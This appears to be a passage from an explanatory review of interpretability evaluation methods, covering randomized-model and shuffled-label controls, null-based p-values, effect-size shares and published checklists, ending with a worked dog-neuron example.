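*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which interpretability scores vary by chance. The researchers ran 300 movie-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights, then correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with sentiment. They used a threshold of p < 0.05 and did not correct for the number of tests. About one correlation in 20 should pass that threshold by chance, and the researchers expect that a standard correction would remove the ones they found.

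The random SAE encoders are a harder case. The best of many random encoder vectors does point slightly toward the concept, so it should keep its advantage on new texts, and no correction for multiple tests would remove it. The problem becomes visible only when a random encoder goes through the same selection as the trained one.

### Blind metrics and narrow metrics

Extra labels can never lower recall. False labels on inactive inputs don't affect it, and false labels on active inputs can only raise it. For an ideal neuron, doubling the labels leaves recall at 1 but lowers precision to 0.5. Similarly, sparse probing can't detect damage to an SAE's decoder, because it never uses the decoder.

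Description scores on random transformers are high for a different reason. They correctly measure whether a description predicts activations, but the claim that the SAE found something the model learned is broader than that. IIA has a similar problem with flexible maps. It correctly measures whether swaps through the map give the predicted answers, but the claim is usually that the network itself carries out the algorithm.

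One of the two faults is easier to find than the other. Anyone who reads the definition of recall can see that it ignores false positives. Discovering that an untrained transformer does well on a description score required an experiment, because the result depends on how text, transformers and SAEs behave together.

Accuracy is between these two extremes. It falls when extra labels are added, but for rare concepts the fall is so small that a reader would probably dismiss it as noise.

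### Comparing the causes with four types of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides the failures of interpretability methods into four types. The table uses the paper's definitions, but the matches in the last column are inferences from the cases.

| Type of failure | Definition | Matching causes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the data, random seed or settings, or ignores the number of tests | Choosing the best of many units, when scores vary by chance |
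| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | None |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | A flexible fitted part |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The score measures something other than what the claim is about | Comparison with chance, information in the input, a flexible fitted part, rare concepts, scoring the most active examples |

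Estimation error can't explain why the average score for a random transformer is about as high as for a trained one, because it pushes scores down as often as up. But it does affect individual scores. When van der Ben and colleagues scored one SAE latent on five random draws of examples, its simulation score ranged from −0.47 to 0.53, and its written description changed from "Biographical information, often including names" on one draw to "Specific names, places, or technical terms" on another.

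None of the seven causes is a form of misspecification. Misspecification produces a poor fit and therefore a low score, so it doesn't explain why scores stayed high. When the correct curves for a model that multiplies two features score 0, the researcher at least knows that something is wrong.

Convincing appearance is missing from the table because it isn't a fault in a result. It explains why people didn't look for one.

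The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, yet mismatch is the most common in these cases. This may be because of how researchers found them. Destroying what a score claims to measure is a good way to expose a mismatch, but it doesn't show that a trained network has two equally faithful circuits. Méloux and colleagues discovered that by searching for every possible explanation.

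### How researchers evaluate explanations

Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, 33% supported it only with chosen examples, 58% included quantitative tests and 22% included a user study. The share that used only chosen examples was falling. An older survey they cite found that just 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 included some evaluation beyond toy examples.

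Randomized controls were rare even among the papers with quantitative tests. Nauta and colleagues list the tests used in 361 papers, including some that only applied or evaluated existing methods. Five randomized a network's weights, and three of those also randomized the training labels. About sixty compared explanations with what experts or annotators expected, which favors explanations that look right. The count of five may be too low because the reviewers didn't read appendices. Most of the review period also came before Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomization tests for saliency maps in 2018.

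A more recent survey doesn't show whether randomized controls have become more common, because none of its questions was about them. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from the 2023 to 2025 editions of three leading machine learning conferences. By its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, which a paper could do on the basis of a deletion curve alone, and 11% claimed to include a user study. These shares are approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked.

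Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 people who had used explanation methods, most of them academics, how they had checked that the explanations were correct. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they checked | Share |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
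| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Didn't check, because the explanations matched their expectations | 14.7% |
| Didn't check, and weren't sure the explanations were correct | 8.8% |

"Sanity checks" could mean almost anything, so the 38.2% who reported them did not necessarily run a randomization test. Some users do accept an explanation because it looks right, though these were only five people (14.7%). Many others may have wanted a better test, since 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

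*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten papers on the inner mechanisms of neural networks. By their criteria, three papers included only a partial version of a test that could have refuted their causal claims, and the other seven included no such test. Eight of the ten relied at least partly on a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim, without separately stating the assumptions that the claim needs. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is.

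Lin and Liu counted tests of the assumptions behind causal claims, not randomized controls. One of the seven papers with no test is the 2023 study in which Anthropic researchers compared a trained one-layer transformer with a randomized one, a control relevant to whether SAE latents reflect training.

Neuroimaging researchers use saliency methods to look for signs of disease in brain scans. In *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) reviewed the use of these methods in more than 300 papers and concluded that studies generally validate their maps in informal and unreliable ways, sometimes relying on intuition, hypotheses or earlier results. They found that Guided Backpropagation was losing popularity, which they attributed to its known limitations, citing Adebayo and colleagues among others. The plain gradient was losing popularity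 too, although it had passed the randomization test. The most widely used group was Grad-CAM and its variants, including Guided Grad-CAM, a method that had failed the test.

### Controls that worked

Some researchers ran the right controls early, so neglect can't be the whole explanation. Conneau and colleagues included untrained encoders when they introduced their probing tasks in 2018, and the results showed how little training added for tense. Any later study that compared a probe only with guessing ignored this published baseline.

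According to Heap and colleagues, auto-interpretability scores clearly separated the trained transformer from the random one in the 2023 Anthropic study, and the trained networks also did better in the 2024 chess study. A researcher who knew of these early results had good reason to think that the scores had passed this test for SAEs.

Those results didn't hold for large language models. Heap and colleagues found that random versions of the smallest Pythia models had relatively low scores, consistent with the Anthropic study, but the gap between random and trained versions was smaller in larger models.

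They suggest that chess differs because of its data. In text, a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and often has its own word, so a latent that only recognizes the word already seems meaningful. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) isn't necessarily rare.

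## A minimal set of tests

Before a researcher offers a score as evidence for an explanation, the score should pass whichever of these tests match the researcher's claim.

| Test | Claim that needs it | Passing result | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the model | The explanation shows something the network learned | The trained network scores clearly higher than networks with random weights | One run through the data per random network for a probe, about 12 GPU-hours for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) |
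| Destroy the labels | The score comes from the property that the labels describe | With random labels, the score falls to chance or far below the real score | Minutes for a probe, a full training run if the network itself must learn the labels |
| Destroy the explanation but keep its surface statistics | The score measures how well the explanation fits the network | The intact explanation beats its damaged copies almost every time | One more round of scoring |
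| Make an irrelevant change | Small differences between scores mean something | The score moves much less than the differences of interest | One round of scoring per change |
| Apply damage in steps | A higher score means a better explanation | Each step lowers the average score | One round of scoring per step |

Researchers have published versions of all five tests, but none of the protocols compared below combines them. The combination, the passing results in the table and the costs are inferences from the cases, except the cost figure for SAEs, which comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

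Some work needs none of these tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts studies of what people understand from an explanation, and exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Browsing saliency maps for ideas is exploratory, for example. But if a researcher uses a number from that browsing to support a claim in a paper, they should run the tests on new data, because the data that suggested an idea will tend to support it.

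### Destroying the model or the labels

To destroy the model, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones and repeats the whole evaluation, including refitting any probe, SAE or alignment map and choosing the best unit again. A probe reused from the trained network would do badly on the random one simply because it was fitted to different activations, and this would make the trained network's score look better than it is.

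Noise can pass this test if the explanation only has to change, as Binder and colleagues proved for saliency maps. Comparing a measure of quality, such as a probe's accuracy, avoids this problem because noise scores poorly on it. A high faithfulness score on a random network is a problem only if someone offers the score as evidence that the network has learned something.

The simplest way to destroy the labels is to shuffle them and fit the probe again. Accuracy on new examples should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, information has probably leaked from the training examples into the test examples. Hewitt and Liang's control task instead gives each word one fixed random label. Accuracy on this task usually stays well above chance, so the researcher should look at the difference between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones.

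For a neuron description, the concept labels are the explanation in numerical form, so the missing-labels and extra-labels tests of Oikarinen and colleagues damage the explanation too. These tests take almost no extra work because they reuse existing activations and labels. They also test the metric rather than any one description, so later users can rely on the published results if their concepts are about as rare and their cutoff for "active" is similar. Results from a comparison with random weights can't be reused this way, so each new claim about what a network learned needs its own comparison.

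### Destroying only the explanation

A damaged explanation should resemble the original in every respect except the one that makes it correct. The permuted null of Selbæk and Hammer does this for curves by shuffling their values. Shuffling preserves the values' average, spread and maximum, so a score that depends only on these statistics can't fall.

The same idea works for other kinds of explanation. A researcher can swap descriptions between units that are active equally often, or shuffle an SAE's decoder vectors among its latents, as Chanin did. For saliency maps, a map from a different photograph is a better replacement than scrambled pixels because it is as smooth as the original.

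Adding noise isn't a substitute for shuffling. Infidelity would have passed a test that used only noise, even though it usually gives a shuffled explanation a better score than the intact one.

### Irrelevant changes and damage in steps

A score should stay about the same under irrelevant changes, such as drawing a new random sample of examples, rewording the description, or adding a constant to the input and adjusting the network's biases to cancel it. The tester first needs to check that the change is irrelevant, because some changes, such as switching to a different baseline image, may alter what the explanation is supposed to show.

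The acceptable amount of movement depends on the size of the difference being compared. If a new draw of examples typically moves a score by 0.05, a difference of 0.03 between two SAEs means little unless the researcher averages over many draws. This test also detects a method that produces new random noise on every run, which the destructive tests can miss.

Damaging an explanation in steps shows whether a score can rank explanations that are all reasonably good. A score that stayed at 0.80 until an explanation was almost completely wrong, then dropped to zero, would pass a test with one severe perturbation but would be useless for choosing between two decent explanations. Selbæk and Hammer added noise in six steps, from 0.1 to 4 times the amplitude of each curve. Their rebuilt-predictions score fell steadily for all four explanation methods and reached zero when the noise was between one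 and two times the amplitude.

They damaged the explanations and left the data alone because noise in the data would change the correct explanation, and the researcher would no longer know which version should score higher.

A score can pass every test and still favor explanations that are of little use to anyone. Selbæk and Hammer give the example of an explanation that spreads its information over forty features. It could reconstruct a model's predictions well but be impossible for a person to follow. Testing whether an explanation helps people requires human participants.

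### Choosing a null

A good null removes what the claim is about and keeps everything else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the following nulls and recommends that papers report which one they used, because different nulls answer different questions. The questions in the table are partly inferred from how each null works.

| Null | What stays intact | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input | Did training contribute to the score at all? |
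| Weights random except the embeddings | The trained word vectors as well | Did the layers add anything to what the word vectors contain? |
| One block re-initialized | All the other trained blocks | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | The distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on these particular neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the number of each label | Could the method score this well if the labels had nothing to do with the inputs? |
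| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network has learned so far | Does the score rise as the network learns the task? |

The natural null for the claim that a language model's layers learn geography keeps the trained embeddings, because the word vectors for place names already carry geographic information. Rotating the activations is a useful test of the claim that a single neuron detects dogs, because it mixes each neuron with all the others. It is uninformative for a linear probe, which can undo the rotation when refitted.

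Two of these nulls may destroy less than they seem to. Skip connections can carry a signal past a re-initialized block, so a score that stays high doesn't prove the block is irrelevant. A checkpoint from the middle of training may already have the ability in question, so its score should be compared with how well it performs the task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* estimates that a null based on a rotation, a re-initialized block or shuffled labels takes no more compute than a single run of the network. Any part that has to be fitted takes additional compute.

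### Calculating a p-value from the nulls

Suppose a researcher scores the real explanation once and B independent nulls, and k of the nulls score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

The formula counts the real result along with the B nulls. If the real result were no different from the nulls, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so its probability of coming first would be 1/(B + 1).

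| Nulls that score at least as high (k) | p with B = 20 | p with B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.0495 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.059 |

With 20 nulls, the p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the result beats all of them. With 100, up to four nulls can beat it. The formula is valid for any number of nulls, but a small number limits how strong the evidence can be. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 nulls.

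Using 239 random networks may be feasible for a probe, but even 20 nulls for an SAE, at 12 hours each, would occupy one GPU for ten days. Korznikov and colleagues trained three of each kind, and with three nulls the formula cannot give a p-value below 0.25. They used t-tests instead, which can give lower p-values with so few runs because they assume that scores follow a bell curve.

The nulls also have to be independent. Twenty random splits of one dataset share most of their examples, so they don't count as twenty separate results. Selbæk and Hammer averaged the results from each dataset into one value before testing, which reduced 2,000 evaluations on real and synthetic data to 13 values.

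### Measuring how much of the score the null explains

A tiny difference can have a very low p-value if the nulls all score about the same, so a paper should also report how large the difference is. One way is to calculate how much of the gain over chance the null achieves:

share = (null − chance) / (real score − chance).

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a fully trained SAE scored 0.721 on single-latent probing, an SAE with a frozen random decoder scored 0.692, and chance was 0.50. The share is

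(0.692 − 0.50) / (0.721 − 0.50) = 0.192 / 0.221 ≈ 0.87.

The null therefore accounts for about 87% of the gain over chance, and learning the decoder adds at most 0.029. That difference of 0.029 is about 1.7 standard errors across three training runs, so the 87% is imprecise.

The share also depends on which null is used. The SAE with a frozen random encoder, the more relevant null for probing, scored 0.638, which accounts for 62% of the gain.

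*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports both significance and size. It found that models answered 20.2% of questions about images just as well without seeing the image. To estimate how many such questions would occur by chance, the researchers shuffled the no-image scores among the questions 999 times, using the same shuffle for every model to preserve each model's average and the similarity between models.

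The shuffled versions averaged 17.0%, and none reached the observed 20.2%. The p-value is therefore 1/1,000, the lowest this test can give, but the observed value is only 3.2 percentage points above the shuffled average. Someone who saw only the p-value might think the whole 20.2% needed an explanation.

### Nulls that are too weak or too strong

A broken null is too easy to beat. The failed JumpReLU SAE on Llama-3-8B scored 0.500 on single-latent probing, which is chance, so with it as the null, training seems to account for the fully trained SAE's entire gain over chance, from 0.500 to 0.798. Another version of the null, which drew its random decoder vectors evenly from all directions, trained normally and scored 0.685, or 62% of that gain. If a null scores exactly at chance when similar ones don't, that is a reason to check it for a fault.

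A null can also score so high that even a strong effect may not exceed it. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) gives an example from a study of moral concepts in language models. The researchers measured how much of a direction lies within a subspace for these concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the null, they drew random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations. In OLMo-3, 95% of these directions scored below 0.26, so a real effect had plenty of room to score higher. In Qwen, the threshold was 0.92, so even a direction that scored 0.9 would not have stood out from the random ones.

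A null made of random directions can score near the maximum when one dimension of the activations varies far more than the others, because most random directions then point along it. Failing to beat such a null is weak evidence against the explanation. Researchers can spot the problem in advance by checking where the null's scores lie between chance and the maximum.

### Published protocols and checklists

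The table compares five published proposals and experiments with the set of tests. The classification is an inference from their instructions.

| Source | Model | Labels | Explanation | Irrelevant change | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | No | No | Yes | Several seeds if feasible | No |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | No | Yes | Through the labels | No | No |
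| Sarpong and Commey | One of the two | One of the two | No | One stability metric | No |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Selbæk and Hammer | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Korznikov and colleagues propose four steps for anyone who introduces a new SAE design:

1. Train the three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE.
2. Score all four on every metric used to argue that the SAE learned meaningful features.
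3. Repeat with several random seeds if feasible.
4. Interpret the gap on each metric separately, without combining them into one verdict.

One round takes about 48 GPU-hours, so three seeds take about 144, or six days on one GPU. Interpreting the metrics separately makes sense because some use only half of the SAE. The protocol doesn't perturb the language model, so an SAE could beat all three baselines and still score just as well on a language model with random weights.

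Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for feature attributions, which they say is not a ratified standard. Most items record choices that another researcher would need to know to repeat the work, such as the baseline and the number of samples. Item 8 calls for the result of at least one test with randomized weights or labels, and item 9 for one faithfulness metric and one stability metric. The last item calls for a statement of the known weaknesses that apply to the setting.

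The checklist sets no pass marks, and an author can satisfy the faithfulness part of item 9 with infidelity, even though infidelity gives better scores to shuffled explanations. One of the two sample reports, for a credit-risk model, gives an infidelity of 0.012 but no stability metric, so it doesn't meet item 9. The other, for an image classifier, gives an insertion-curve area of 0.74 but not the area for a random order of pixels, which a reader would need to interpret the 0.74. Such a checklist makes an evaluation easier to repeat, but an author can complete it without showing that the score means anything.

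For circuits, the protocol in *Understanding AI from the Inside* has four parts. The researcher disables the circuit and measures how much the behavior degrades, then replaces everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behavior remains. Both results need a comparison with random components of the same size. The researcher also swaps the circuit's activations between inputs to see whether the output changes accordingly, and checks that interventions on the circuit don't affect other behaviors. The five tests lack this last check, which is worth adding for any causal claim because disabling an important component may damage everything the network does.

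### One evaluation taken through the whole set

Suppose a researcher claims that training gave an image classifier a neuron for dogs. The researcher tested the classifier on 10,000 photographs, 500 of which show dogs, and picked the neuron whose activity correlates best with the dog labels out of the 512 in a layer. This neuron is active on 500 photographs, 320 of which show dogs, so the correlation is 0.62. The results on random networks and new photographs are invented for this example, and the other results follow from the counts.

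To test whether the score depends on what the network learned, the researcher makes 100 copies of the network with random weights and picks the neuron with the highest correlation from the 512 in each. These correlations average 0.20, and the highest is 0.26. None of them reaches the original network's score, so the p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. Running 100 networks on 10,000 photographs takes a million runs, which is fewer than the number of images in ImageNet's training set.

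The researcher then shuffles the dog labels among the photographs and picks the best neuron again. With 10,000 photographs, a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the best of 512 should be about three times that, or 0.03. This is a fairer value for chance than zero because it includes the effect of picking the best neuron. The random networks therefore account for (0.20 − 0.03)/(0.62 − 0.03), or about 29%, of the gain over chance.

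The researcher destroys the explanation by replacing "dogs" with equally common concepts. The neuron is active on 60 of the 500 photographs of cats, a correlation of 0.07, and on 5 of the 500 photographs of cars, a correlation of −0.04. Both are far below 0.62, so the score depends on which concept the description names, not only on how common that concept is.

To test an irrelevant change, the researcher scores the same neuron on 10,000 new photographs and gets 0.60. This result also shows that picking the best neuron had not inflated the original score by much. Adding a constant to all the neuron's activations leaves the correlation unchanged.

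Finally, the researcher adds false dog labels to randomly chosen photographs in steps.

| False labels added | Correlation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 125 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The correlation falls at every step as the researcher adds false labels. It also falls, to 0.43, if the researcher instead deletes half of the true labels. Recall, the share of active photographs with a dog label, rises slightly with each addition of false labels, so it would have failed the test.

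The researcher can now say that training produced a neuron that responds to dogs much more selectively than any neuron in the random networks. The description is still incomplete, since the neuron misses 180 dogs and is active on 180 other photographs. None of the tests shows that the classifier uses the neuron to recognize dogs. To show that, the researcher would have to switch the neuron off, compare the damage with the damage from switching off other neurons that are active equally often, and check that the network still recognizes cats and cars.
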